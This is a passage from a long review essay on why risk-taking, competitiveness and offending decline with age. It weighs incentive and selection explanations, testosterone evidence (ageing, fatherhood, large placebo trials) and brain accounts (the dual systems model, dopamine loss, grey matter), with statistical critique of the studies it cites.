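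*How Does CEO Age Affect Firm Risk?* offers some support for an explanation based on incentives. It finds that older chief executives invest too little in research, judging by how their spending responds to their companies' opportunities, and that their companies' lower risk comes specifically through research spending. Companies with more effective corporate governance do not show these associations. If age made executives better at judging risk, good boards would have no reason to stop them acting on that judgement. The result fits better with executives following their own preferences when nobody restrains them, although it does not show whether their motive is caution, a wish for a quiet life or concern for their final bonus.

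Boards may also choose older chief executives for companies that are already stable. A manufacturer may prefer a 62-year-old with decades in the industry, while a young software company is often still run by the founder who started it at 28. The older executive would then run the less volatile company without having caused its stability.

### Wanting rank, holding it and having the chance to contest it

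People who reach high office are not typical of their age, and this alone could hide a decline with age in the wish for rank. Suppose the wish follows a bell curve, and nobody reaches the top without scoring at least two standard deviations above the average young adult. About 2.3% of young adults pass that threshold, and their average score is 2.37. If ageing lowers everyone's score by half a standard deviation, only 0.6% of older people pass, but their average score is 2.32, just 0.05 lower. The main change is in how many people still seek high office, which a study of leaders alone can't detect.

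This kind of selection does seem to occur. Orth and colleagues cite studies in which more narcissistic people were more likely to reach leadership positions and higher managerial ranks. They also found that people's levels of narcissism relative to others are largely stable, with correlations of about 0.7 for agentic and antagonistic narcissism over an average of eleven years, after correcting for measurement error. Someone with an unusually strong desire for admiration at 40 is therefore likely to still have it at 51, when he may be leading a company.

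Studies of leaders also miss the steepest part of the decline. Violence falls fastest in the twenties and thirties, but few people become president or chief executive before forty, so comparing a leader of 50 with one of 70 doesn't show how either changed between 20 and 35.

Everyone else who competes less may do so because they want rank less, already have it or lack the chance to gain it. A professor with a permanent post no longer needs to compete for one. A warehouse worker of 58 may want promotion as much as ever but know that his employer promotes people in their thirties. Both would look less competitive than they did at 30, even if they wanted rank just as much.

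A 50-year-old who enters an age-group race may dislike competition, or may be fiercely competitive but unable to keep up with people of 25, and it is hard to tell which from the choice alone. Garratt, Weinberger and Johnson (2011), in *Age and Gender Differences in Competition Aversion*, studied a mile race that offered a highly competitive elite event alongside age-group races with the same course, the same entry fee and no cash prize. The age-group races attracted slower runners and also runners who preferred less competition. Fast young men almost always entered the elite race, while a sizable minority of fast young women did not. Running times help to separate ability from preference because they show who could have done well in the elite race, but there is no such measure in offices and governments.

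The arithmetic experiments remove much of this ambiguity because everyone gets the same opportunity to compete against a stranger, and a participant's job or reputation gives no protection. People in their fifties accept the contest at least as often as people in their twenties or thirties, which is evidence against a general loss of the desire to compete by midlife. The results are less clear for the years after 50, when willingness to compete fell in one of the three experiments.

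Whether secure rank explains why older people compete less is harder to test, because an experimenter can't easily take rank away. The most informative cases would be older people who have just lost their position, such as managers whose company has been taken over or politicians whose party has removed them. If their wish for rank had faded, they should mostly accept the loss. If they had stopped competing only because nobody threatened their position, they should start again, as far as their health and the job market allow.

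## Hormones: natural decline and experiments that raise them

Older people may compete less because a hormone that encourages competition declines with age. The hormone most often proposed is testosterone, which men have far more of than women. If this explanation is right, testosterone should fall at roughly the ages when people become less violent and less willing to take risks, and giving people more of it should make them bolder or more competitive.

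### Testosterone from puberty to old age

Herbert (2018), in *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, describes three surges of testosterone in males. The first begins about ten weeks after conception and affects how the brain develops. The second comes soon after birth and is still poorly understood. The third brings on puberty and continues for the rest of a man's life. The testes make about thirty times as much testosterone after puberty as before it, according to a review by Fraile-Martínez, Ortega and García-Montero (2026), *Understanding the Secular Decline in Testosterone*. The review gives a normal range of 300 to 916 nanograms per decilitre of blood (ng/dl) for men and about 15 to 46 for women.

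In industrial societies, men's testosterone levels peak in their twenties. *The male biological clock is ticking* (Pasqualotto, Borges Júnior and Pasqualotto, 2008) puts the decline at around 1% a year after 30. At that rate, a man has about 82% of his peak level at 50 and 67% at 70.

Testosterone varies more between men of the same age than it falls in an average man over twenty years. Mazur, Westerman and Mueller (2013), in *Is Rising Obesity Causing a Secular (Age-Independent) Decline in Testosterone*, analysed blood samples from 991 American Air Force veterans. In 1982 the men's testosterone averaged 638 ng/dl, with a standard deviation of 176. Twenty years of decline at 1% a year would lower an average man's level by about 116 ng/dl, or two thirds of a standard deviation. If levels follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man of 50 would have more testosterone than a randomly chosen man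 of 30 about a third of the time.

The decline may not be universal. Mazur and colleagues mention anthropologists' reports of little or no decline with age in non-industrial communities, though the samples were small.

### Lower levels in recent generations

Men of 40 today seem to have less testosterone than men of 40 had several decades ago. *Temporal trends in serum testosterone and luteinizing hormone levels* (Santi, Spaggiari and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,256 papers covering more than a million healthy men, and its regression shows a fall of about 2 ng/dl per calendar year, or 0.37% of the average level. Fraile-Martínez and colleagues synthesised 1,257 studies and found a steeper fall of 0.56% a year.

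Santi and colleagues sorted their results by the year of the blood test, not by year of birth, so the trend could be a cohort effect, a period effect or both. Suppose ageing really costs men 1% a year, and the level at any given age is also falling by 0.56% a year. The apparent effect of ageing then depends on the reason for the second fall and on how researchers study it:

| Reason for the fall at a given age | Loss per year when comparing men of different ages | Loss per year when following the same men |
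|---|---|---|
| Men born later have less all their lives | 0.44% | 1.00% |
| Everyone's level is dropping | 1.00% | 1.56% |

A single survey could miss more than half of the loss, or a long follow-up could exaggerate it by half.

The veterans show how large the discrepancy can be. Their average fell from 638 ng/dl in 1982 to 431 in 2002, a drop of 207, although comparing men twenty years apart in age predicted a drop of about 100 at most. In a statistical model that also allowed for weight and marriage, Mazur and colleagues found that testosterone fell by 8.9 ng/dl per calendar year and was 3.9 higher for each later year of birth. They treat the 8.9 as a decline separate from ageing, but with year of birth held fixed it includes ageing. In the notation used earlier for age (α), period (π) and cohort (γ),

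$$\alpha+\pi=-8.9,\qquad \gamma-\alpha=3.9,\qquad\text{so}\quad \pi+\gamma=-5.0$$

The level at a given age therefore fell by about 5 ng/dl a year, or 0.8% of the starting average. Weight gain explains only part of the veterans' loss, because the men who gained little or no weight still lost 117 ng/dl.

Other evidence on the trend conflicts. Finnish men in their sixties averaged about 630 ng/dl of testosterone if born between 1913 and 1922 and 400 if born between 1942 and 1951, but an American national survey found no significant change between 1988 and 2004. Chodick, Epstein and Shalev (2020), in *Secular trends in testosterone*, report a fall in most age groups among 102,334 Israeli men tested from 2006 to 2019. The men were tested through their health service, and the reasons for ordering a test may have changed over those years.

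Changes in laboratory methods could also create a false trend. Santi and colleagues found no decline among the studies that used mass spectrometry, generally the most accurate technique. But hardly any of those studies dated from before 2000, so they could easily have missed a slow fall. Given these doubts, 1% a year is a reasonable working figure for the effect of ageing, but the true rate could be half that or somewhat more.

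### Crime falls first

Testosterone rises at puberty, at roughly the same time as offending. Men's offending and road deaths later drop steeply while their testosterone is still at or near its peak. In Germany, for example, the male death rate on the roads more than halves between the early twenties and the early thirties. Testosterone is usually estimated to have hardly begun to fall by then.

It is possible to calculate how sensitive crime would have to be to testosterone for so small a hormonal change to matter. Suppose offending halves between 20 and 35, while testosterone falls by 5% (1% a year from the age of 30). If offending is proportional to testosterone raised to some power *k*, then

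$$0.95^{\,k}=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\quad k=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95}\approx 13.5$$

A man with 20% more testosterone than another man of the same age would then offend about twelve times as often, because 1.2 to the power of 13.5 is about 12. Differences of 20% are common, so a blood test would be one of the best predictors of crime, but the actual link between testosterone and aggression is weak.

Testosterone could still affect offending in a way that does not depend on its current level. For instance, the surge at puberty might alter the brain for years afterwards. But then something other than the later decline in testosterone must explain why men stop offending.

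### How contests change testosterone

In many animals, testosterone and behaviour affect each other, whereas the comparison so far assumes that the effect runs only from testosterone to behaviour. The biologist John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the *challenge hypothesis* in 1990 to explain why testosterone rises and falls so much in male birds. According to the hypothesis, a male's testosterone rises when he faces rivals, which helps him to fight them, and drops when he has young to care for. Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone*, an interview with researchers in the field, gives the reasoning that a male with young no longer needs a drive to find and compete for mates, and that this drive might distract him.

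Mazur's *biosocial model of status* applies a similar idea to human rank. It holds that testosterone encourages people to gain or defend high status, whether or not they hurt anyone (Kaltwasser, Mikac and colleagues, 2017, *No Robust Association between Static Markers of Testosterone*). The paper cites a study of prisoners in which aggressive men and dominant men who were not aggressive both had more testosterone than men who were neither aggressive nor dominant.

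Winning a contest raises a man's testosterone, which makes him readier for the next one, while losing lowers it and leaves him more likely to withdraw. Herbert reports that men's levels rise after a challenge or a competitive success and fall under persistent stress or fear.

This feedback makes a low testosterone level in an older man hard to interpret. A 55-year-old salesman may have stopped competing for the top accounts because his testosterone fell, or it may have fallen because he no longer has contests to win. A single measurement can't show which came first.

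### New fathers

Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, measured the same men before and after some of them had children. According to PsyPost's *Fathers biologically wired to provide offspring care*, they followed 624 men in the Philippines for four and a half years, from about age 21 to 26. Earlier studies had found that fathers had less testosterone than other men, but they compared different people at one time, so they couldn't rule out that men with little testosterone were more likely to settle down.

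Single men with high morning testosterone at the start of the study were more likely to have a partner and a child by the end. HealthDay's *Fatherhood Decreases Waking, Evening Testosterone Levels* reports that the new fathers' median morning level then fell by 26% and their median evening level by 34%, much more than in men who stayed single and childless. Fathers who spent three or more hours a day on childcare had lower levels than fathers who spent none.

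At 1% a year, ageing would take about thirty years to produce a 26% fall. These men had a fall of that size in under five years, at an age when offending usually declines. This makes fatherhood a more promising hormonal explanation for calmer behaviour than ageing itself.

The size of the fall is uncertain, however. The future fathers began with high readings, some of which must have been high by chance, so a second reading would tend to be lower even without a baby. The drop may also be partly temporary. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period*, a review of studies of new fathers, finds that testosterone recovers in the months after the birth. In one study it was already 15% higher two days after the birth than on the day of the birth.

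It is also unclear how much the change affects behaviour. In *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior* (2026), first-time fathers with lower testosterone responded more sensitively to their babies, but the study could not establish which caused which, and earlier results were mixed. Responding more sensitively to a baby also does not show that a man has become less interested in beating his rivals.

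### Testosterone and behaviour in the same people

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of the link between testosterone and aggression than any one sample. Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Book and colleagues that found only a weak positive relationship in humans. They suggest this may be partly because studies often rely on people's own reports of their aggression. Votinov, Knyazeva and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, cite a meta-analysis that also found a small positive correlation between testosterone and risk-taking.

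Inoue and colleagues thought the link might depend on rank, which could make it look weak on average. They studied a Japanese university rugby team in which older students strictly outrank younger ones. The players played the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other person rejects the split, both get nothing.

Each man's score was the amount he offered minus the smallest amount he would accept. With 1,000 yen to divide, a man who offers 500 but would accept 100 scores 400, which suggests that he yields easily. A man who offers 300 but won't accept less than 400 scores −100, because he expects more from others than he gives them. Inoue and colleagues treat low scores as a sign of dominance.

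Thirty players took part twice, two years apart. Higher testosterone was linked to yielding more when they were juniors and less once they had become seniors. This fits the idea that testosterone accompanies whatever behaviour helps a man's standing, since a junior on such a team gains nothing by defying his seniors.

The title is still too strong, because nobody in the study received testosterone. The pattern among juniors also didn't reappear in the players who were juniors the second time, and the amounts that men offered and demanded, taken separately, weren't consistently related to testosterone. The clearest result was that players behaved more dominantly once they had gained seniority, although their average testosterone hadn't changed significantly, which suggests that rank mattered more than the hormone.

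Some researchers treat a ring finger that is long relative to the index finger as a sign of high testosterone before birth, and a wide face as a sign of high testosterone at puberty. Kaltwasser and colleagues measured both in 175 people who played the Ultimatum Game. Neither measure predicted who would reject unfair offers, and the few links with assertiveness and cooperation were weak and depended on the choice of analysis. The two measures were also unrelated to each other. They may be such poor indicators of past testosterone that we can learn little about the hormone itself from this study.

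### Trials that raise testosterone

To find out whether testosterone changes behaviour, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive it or a placebo. For years, most such trials were small. Votinov and colleagues gave 40 young men testosterone gel in one session and a placebo in another. Testosterone made the men take more risks when the choices involved gains and fewer when they involved losses. The researchers had expected more risk in both cases. Each half of the task had only five choices per session.

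Results from other small trials conflict. One reported that testosterone shifted men's investments towards riskier shares, while another found no consistent effect on economic decisions. *Testosterone enhances men's sensitivity to the negative outcomes of risky choices* (Dolan, 2023) describes a third, in which men given testosterone reacted more strongly to bad results after taking a risk. That might make them more careful.

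Such conflicts are common when samples are small. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With 20 people per group that is 0.32, so a difference must exceed about 0.62 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result will be at least three times the true size, and a few will point the wrong way. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish mostly exaggerated estimates of the effect.

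*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), the largest trial, avoids this problem. It recruited 1,000 men aged 18 to 45. Half put testosterone gel in their noses and half used a placebo gel. Earlier work found that this dose raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%. Half an hour later, the men began a series of games for real money. They chose between lotteries, shared money with strangers, gave to charity and decided whether to earn a fixed rate for their work or compete for a higher one.

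The researchers had published their predictions before looking at the data, and none of the nine held up. The share of men who chose to compete was 1.9 percentage points higher with testosterone (95% interval −4.1 to 7.9). Testosterone had no significant effect on risk-taking, and the trial gives strong evidence against an increase of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Men who had rated themselves as dominant before the experiment did not respond differently from the rest. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (2026) reports another null result from 1,000 men, on a test of whether people question the first answer that comes to mind.

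The dose was large compared with the effect of ageing. A man who has lost a third of his testosterone by 70 would need a 50% rise to return to his level at 30, and this gel raises it by more than that. If men became cautious simply because they had less testosterone in their blood when they made a decision, the trial should have detected that effect.

But the trial raised testosterone for only a few hours, whereas ageing lowers it over decades. Testosterone acts partly by switching genes on and off, which starts only after 30 to 45 minutes and can go on for days. The men were also young, so most probably had plenty of testosterone already, and adding more might do little even if restoring a very low level would matter. The games also involved no physical danger or chance to intimidate anyone. Dreber and colleagues note that earlier studies using the same method did find effects on aggression.

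Trials in older men would be more informative, because many of them take testosterone for months or years, though doctors don't usually prescribe it to change how they compete or take risks. Pasqualotto and colleagues' review discusses its effects on bone, muscle and body fat, but not on these behaviours. The review also lists irritability among the symptoms of low testosterone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing testosterone makes men peaceful. Such a trial could test the theory at little extra cost by adding competition experiments, driving records and reports from the men's families.

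### Cortisol, women and menopause

According to the *dual-hormone hypothesis*, testosterone encourages people to pursue status only when cortisol, a hormone released under stress, is low. Herbert says that cortisol may increase with age, so in theory it could gradually suppress testosterone's effects. The evidence for the hypothesis is poor. Inoue and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the combined effect of the two hormones was very small and varied widely between studies. They found no such effect in their rugby players, and Dreber and colleagues found none in the predicted direction in their 1,000 men.

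Much less is known about hormones and status-seeking in women. Their testosterone declines before menopause and then levels off or rises slightly, according to Fraile-Martínez and colleagues, and there is no consistent evidence that it has fallen from one generation to the next. The main trial of longer treatment gave 200 menopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. Dreber and colleagues report that neither hormone affected the women's economic choices, but the trial was too small to detect modest effects.

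Indirect evidence also suggests that menopause plays a small role at most. Menopause usually comes at around 50, long after women's offending has declined. In surveys, the gap between men's and women's willingness to take risks stays roughly constant with age. If oestrogen had a strong effect on attitudes to risk, women's willingness should drop relative to men's around menopause, when oestrogen falls sharply.

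### How much of the decline hormones can explain

Falling testosterone probably explains very little of the drop in violence and dangerous driving during the twenties and early thirties, because the hormone declines too late. The testosterone surge at puberty is a more plausible explanation for the earlier rise in these behaviours.

The decline in testosterone could still have a modest effect on risk-taking in later life. A loss of 1% a year from age 30 to 70 is slightly smaller, on a logarithmic scale, than the increase in the 2025 trial. That trial's results imply that testosterone raised risk-taking by about 0.08 standard deviations, so forty years of decline might lower it by about 0.07. The smallest estimate from the German survey is a fall of 0.28 over the same period. Testosterone's true share of that fall could be larger than these figures suggest, because laboratory tasks are noisier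 than survey questions. It could also be zero, because an effect of 0.08 was too small to distinguish from chance even in this trial. Allowing for testosterone also made little difference to the age pattern in Tisdall and colleagues' volunteers.

The hormonal theory explains status-seeking worst. People become more assertive between 20 and 40, and in one experiment their willingness to compete for money rose until about 50. Men's testosterone is flat or falling for most of that time. If testosterone were the main source of the desire to compete, men of 50 should have been less willing to compete than men of 30.

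Hormones could matter more as a link between a man's circumstances and his behaviour. Becoming a father may lower testosterone by as much as decades of ageing do, and losing contests may lower it too. To show that lower testosterone makes men less combative, researchers would need to find that the fathers whose testosterone fell most were also the ones who fought and competed less than they had before.

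## The brain: adolescent reward, adult control and the loss of dopamine

Men's testosterone falls too late to explain why they offend less in their late twenties, so researchers have also looked for causes in the brain. One explanation is that teenagers take risks because rewards excite them more than they did in childhood, while their self-control is still immature. Another is that people grow more cautious throughout adulthood because they slowly lose dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells and helps motivate people to pursue rewards.

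### Reward first, control later

Psychologists explain teenage risk-taking with the *dual systems model*. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes two networks of brain regions that mature at different times. The first responds to rewards and lies mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Its dopamine pathways change the most shortly after puberty, when rewards produce a stronger response. People use the second network, at the sides of the prefrontal cortex and further back, to plan and to restrain impulses. It is among the last parts of the brain to mature.

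In mid-adolescence, rewards are most attractive while control is still weak, and risk-taking peaks. Later, the response to rewards weakens, control keeps improving and risk-taking falls. A sixteen-year-old boy who races a friend home may know as well as his father does that he could crash. On this account, he races because the prospect excites him more than it would his father and because he finds it harder to stop himself.

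Strang and colleagues note that the same attraction to rewards could lead one teenager to drugs and another to work harder at school or try harder to win other people's admiration. The model could therefore explain a peak in both status-seeking and recklessness during youth.

### Eleven countries

Most early evidence for the model came from the United States and Western Europe, where many adults expect teenagers to be a little wild. In *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking* (2017), Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues looked for the same pattern among 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden.

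They combined three measures of sensation seeking. Participants answered questions about thrills, played a version of the Iowa Gambling Task and drove a simulated car towards traffic lights that turned yellow, where they could brake or risk driving on. Self-regulation was also measured in three ways, with questions about planning, a puzzle in which a longer pause before the first move counted as better control, and a test in which participants named the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. The table gives average scores on three of the six measures.

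| Age | Thrill-seeking answers (0–100) | Junctions entered without braking | Ink colours named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 56.0 | 41.7% | 85.7% |
| 14–15 | 56.8 | 45.0% | 90.7% |
| 18–21 | 62.2 | 43.5% | 93.1% |
| 26–30 | 56.2 | 38.7% | 92.5% |

The combined score for sensation seeking peaked at age 19, and self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26. Both results fit the model, although the peak in sensation seeking is low. On the fitted curve, 19-year-olds score about 0.25 standard deviations above ten-year-olds and 0.4 above 30-year-olds.

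When each country was analysed separately, sensation seeking rose and then fell with age, as expected, in seven of the eleven. It kept rising with age in Jordan and had no clear age pattern in Colombia, Cyprus and Sweden. Differences this small are easy to miss with about 300 to 540 participants per country, so the exceptions are weak evidence against the model.

The measures are a bigger worry. The three measures of sensation seeking correlated with one another at only 0.03 to 0.07, so they can hardly reflect a single strong disposition. The score on the gambling task was the increase in how often people played the profitable decks, so it partly reflects learning. Steinberg and colleagues also tested each person only once and scanned nobody's brain. They didn't analyse men and women separately, so their results can't show whether young men are a special case.

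### Whether the gap peaks

According to the model, risk-taking depends on the gap between sensation seeking and control. Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the gap*, point out that most tests never measure that gap or follow it as people age. The curves from the eleven countries show why this matters. If *x* is a person's age minus 18, and both combined scores are multiplied by 100, the fitted curves, measured from their values at 18, are

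$$S = 0.35x - 0.19x^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = 2.60x - 0.20x^2$$

for sensation seeking (*S*) and control (*C*). The gap is therefore

$$S - C = -2.25x + 0.01x^2$$

which is widest at age ten and narrows every year until 30. It has no adolescent peak, because control improves faster than sensation seeking rises.

Defenders of the model can reply that the two scores have no common unit, so a point of control may not offset a point of sensation seeking. If control counts for only a third as much, the gap peaks at about age sixteen. But the model has no set weight for control, and researchers who choose one after seeing the data can move the peak to suit the theory.

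It is also hard to show that the gap matters in itself. If risk-taking is proportional to the gap, then

$$\text{risk} = b(S - C) = bS - bC$$

which is what we would expect if sensation seeking and poor control each raised risk-taking independently. Meisel and colleagues acknowledge that even the method they recommend can't separate an effect of the gap from the effects of its two parts.

### Averages and individuals

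An average curve can have a peak even if few people follow it. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, analysed questionnaires from 7,558 young Americans between the ages of 12 and 25, though a quarter of them answered only once. The researchers sorted them into three groups according to how their answers changed:

- About 31% scored higher on sensation seeking than on impulse control at every age.
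- About 37% had similar scores on both until mid-adolescence, after which control moved ahead.
- The rest scored higher on control throughout.

No group showed the pattern the dual systems model predicts, in which sensation seeking exceeds control in the mid-teens and control exceeds sensation seeking in adulthood. No group matched a rival version either, in which the two end up equal. Sensation seeking rose and then fell as expected only in the second group, where the fitted rise was about 0.04 points on a four-point scale.

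The first group used the most tobacco, marijuana and alcohol, so an excess of sensation seeking over control goes with risky behaviour. But for about a third of these young people, the excess seems to be a lasting trait rather than a stage. They resemble Moffitt's life-course-persistent group, but her adolescence-limited group has no counterpart here.

However, the sizes of these groups depend on how the questions were worded. Agreeing that one enjoys taking risks may not be equivalent to disagreeing that planning spoils the fun. If the researchers had asked about more extreme risks, sensation-seeking scores would have been lower and fewer people would have seemed to lack control.

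Another longitudinal study supports the model better. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* reports average scores for more than 1,100 young people at each of five ages from 11 to 20. Sensation seeking and delinquency both peaked at 15, when the gap between sensation seeking and self-regulation was also widest. But self-regulation fell between 11 and 15 and had only partly recovered by 20, whereas the model predicts steady improvement.

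### Disputed evidence from scans and tasks

In 2012 the psychologists Pfeifer and Allen objected that few studies had linked brain development to what teenagers do outside the laboratory. Strang and colleagues replied that an untested theory isn't necessarily wrong, and that brain scanning studies are usually too small to test this link. Detecting even a strong correlation of 0.5 between brain activity and behaviour takes about 60 participants under the strict statistical standards of brain imaging, and most developmental studies had fewer than 40 in each age group.

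Strang and colleagues give a weaker reply to another objection, that some studies find more activity in teenagers' control regions than in adults' and others find less. They argue that activity should be lower in teenagers if a task measures how readily people use control, and higher if it measures how efficiently they use it. But they admit that it is difficult to tell which a task measures. Unless researchers decide this before scanning anyone, they can reconcile either result with the model.

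Critics also question whether teenage risk-taking is a failure of control. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* distinguishes sensation seeking from acting without thinking, which is linked to poorer working memory. A girl who saves for months to go skydiving is seeking a thrill, but she is also planning ahead and waiting for a reward.

Some tasks, such as Rosenbaum and colleagues' point machines, show no adolescent peak. Grubb, Tymula and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroanatomy accounts for age-related changes in risk preferences*, also mention earlier work in which adolescents avoided gambles with stated odds more than young adults did. A common explanation is that self-control matures later for exciting situations than for calm ones, so a quiet laboratory might miss the peak. Steinberg and colleagues cite evidence that self-control may reach adult levels at around 15 when little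 is at stake emotionally, but only in the mid-twenties when people are aroused. But participants in the eleven countries also worked alone at a computer, and the peak appeared there, which is odd if calm conditions hide it.

The model is still a plausible explanation for why offending rises in the teens and begins to fall soon afterwards. It explains the decline after 25 less well, because self-regulation has levelled off by then and only a continuing fall in sensation seeking could lower risk-taking further.

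### Dopamine in later adulthood

A brain cell releases dopamine, which binds to *receptors* on neighbouring cells, and *transporters* carry it back for reuse. Researchers can estimate the density of both in a living brain by injecting a weakly radioactive substance that attaches to them. *Epigenetic Regulation of Modulatory Neurotransmitter System Integrity in the Aging Brain* reports that such studies have consistently found fewer transporters and fewer receptors of one main type in the striatum of older adults. *Age-associated changes in the hippocampal-ventral striatum-ventral tegmental loop* describes similar receptor losses in every brain region that one research group examined, including the frontal cortex.

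Rutledge, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan*, put the loss of receptors and transporters at up to 10% per decade in many brain areas. At that upper rate, a person of 70 would have

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59% of the density at age 20. The loss of signalling could be smaller, because having fewer transporters leaves released dopamine in place for longer.

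Dopamine loss is too gradual to explain the steep fall in crime well. By 35 a person would have lost at most about 15%, while offending can halve between 20 and 35. Dopamine loss is a better candidate for explaining the slow decline in willingness to take risks across adulthood.

### Gambles on a phone

Rutledge and colleagues predicted that if dopamine loss makes people cautious, it should do so mainly when they have something to gain. They tested this with a free phone game that 25,189 people aged 18 to 69 played between 2013 and 2014. Each player made 30 choices between a certain outcome and a spinner with two equally likely outcomes. In *gain trials*, a player might choose between a certain 45 points and a spinner that gave 95 or nothing. In *loss trials*, players could lose points with either option. In *mixed trials*, the certain option was zero and the spinner could win or lose points.

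Older players gambled less in gain trials. The correlation with age was −0.10, and each age group gambled less than the one below it. Players in their sixties took 8% fewer of these gambles than players aged 18 to 24. In loss trials, age made no detectable difference to how often players gambled to avoid a loss. In mixed trials, older players gambled very slightly more.

Random errors can't easily explain this result, because players of every age made the same choice about 70% of the time when they faced similar options twice. The decline was similar in Britain and the United States, on both main kinds of phone, and among people with and without degrees.

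A correlation of −0.10 means that age accounts for only about 1% of the variation between players. The study was also cross-sectional, and its players were unpaid. Rutledge and colleagues reasonably argue that unfamiliarity with computer games should have affected all three kinds of trial. But younger generations might find winning points more exciting for other reasons, or older players might care less about points they can't spend.

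### The parameter that links age to a drug

The prediction came from an earlier experiment in which the same research group gave young volunteers *L-DOPA*, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. A standard dose of 150 milligrams increased gambling in gain trials by 5% on average, but not in loss or mixed trials. Ageing also affected gambling only in gain trials, but reduced it.

To compare the two more precisely, the researchers used a model that separates two reasons for gambling. One is how much a player values the possible prizes. In the model, a gain of *v* points has a value of *v* raised to the power α, so if α is below 1, doubling the prize less than doubles its value. At the men's average α of 0.86, the certain 45 points are worth 26.4 and the even chance of 95 points is worth 25.1, so the certain option is slightly better even though the gamble yields more points on average.

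The other reason is an attraction to possible rewards that operates regardless of their value, which the researchers call *Pavlovian*, after Pavlov's experiments on automatic responses to signals of food. They represent it with the parameter β. If a player would gamble with probability *q* on value alone, the probability in a gain trial becomes

$$P = \begin{cases}(1-\beta)\,q + \beta & \text{if } \beta \ge 0\\ (1+\beta)\,q & \text{if } \beta < 0\end{cases}$$

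If *q* is 0.60, a β of 0.1 raises the probability of gambling to 0.64, and a β of −0.1 lowers it to 0.54. Bad gambles help to distinguish β from α. When the spinner is so poor that *q* is nearly zero, a player with a β of 0.1 still gambles a tenth of the time, whereas a player who only values large prizes highly almost never does.

In the drug experiment, only β changed. In the phone game, β fell with age (correlations of −0.09 for men and −0.06 for women), while the correlations for α were less than half as strong. Age and the drug therefore seem to act mainly on the same part of the decision.

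A partial replication supports this result. *Age-dependent Pavlovian biases influence motor decision-making* found that the attraction of rewards again weakened with age in a game that required physical movements. But older players were also more strongly put off by possible punishments, and the parameter for how they valued outcomes changed as well. The difference between gains and losses may therefore depend on the game.

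If the phone results do apply outside the game, dopamine loss may do little to stop people fighting for dominance, even if it makes them less eager for gambles with no possible loss. A man who starts a fight could gain standing, or lose it and be injured. His choice is most like a mixed trial, in which older players gambled no less than younger ones.

### Grey matter and risk

Grubb and colleagues studied the brain's structure instead of its chemistry. They focused on a small region in the right posterior parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the head, because young adults with less *grey matter* there (tissue rich in nerve cell bodies) had been more cautious in earlier work. Fifty-two people aged 18 to 88 each made 60 choices between a certain $5 and a lottery with stated odds, and were paid according to one of their choices.

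Older participants were more cautious. In the fitted model, α fell from 0.61 at age 21 to 0.42 at age 90. At those values, a 21-year-old would value a 50% chance of $20 at about $6.40 and so prefer it to the certain $5. A 90-year-old would value it at about $3.80 and take the $5.

Older participants also had less grey matter in the parietal region (a correlation of −0.66). When the researchers used both age and grey matter to predict willingness to gamble, only grey matter made a difference. They conclude that the loss of grey matter, rather than age itself, accounts for the caution.

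The data do not support a conclusion that strong. With grey matter in the model, the estimated effect of one year of age on α shrank from −0.003 to −0.0004, but the 95% interval around the second figure runs from about −0.004 to +0.003, which includes the original effect. Because age and grey matter are closely related, 52 people are too few to separate their effects reliably. The conclusion does get some support from the difference in how well the two were measured. The researchers knew everyone's exact age but could measure grey matter only imperfectly, so age should have been the better predictor if the two mattered equally.

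Grubb and colleagues describe theirs as the third set of data to link this region to willingness to take risks. A search of the whole brain found no region that predicted risk-taking, but such a search needs a very strict threshold and could easily miss a moderate effect in so few people. *High Self-Control Reduces Risk Preference* poses a bigger problem. It used a different gambling task and found the reverse, that people with more grey matter in the right posterior parietal cortex gambled less. The centre of that area was only about 12 millimetres from the centre of the area Grubb and colleagues used. Until someone explains the difference, thinning in this region is a possible cause of caution worth investigating, but not an established one.

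### What scans and drugs can show about cause

A brain scan can show what accompanies caution without showing what causes it. For example, poor health could both thin the cortex and make a person careful with money. A weak response to rewards is also hard to interpret. Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008), in *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, gave healthy volunteers a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. The volunteers chose riskier lotteries, but unexpected large wins produced less activity in their reward regions. The researchers suggest that people with a weaker response may seek bigger prizes to compensate. If so, a weak response in an older person's scan could in principle accompany either more caution or less.

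Placebo-controlled drug trials are better evidence of cause. Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) confirmed in *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity* that L-DOPA makes people more inclined to gamble, regardless of the size of the prize. But in *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, a study of 87 healthy adults, the same dose had no overall effect on impulsive choice and made the more impulsive participants less inclined to gamble for gains. Too little dopamine and too much may both make people impulsive. If so, the effect of losing dopamine would depend on how much a person had to begin with, and ageing could make some people bolder.

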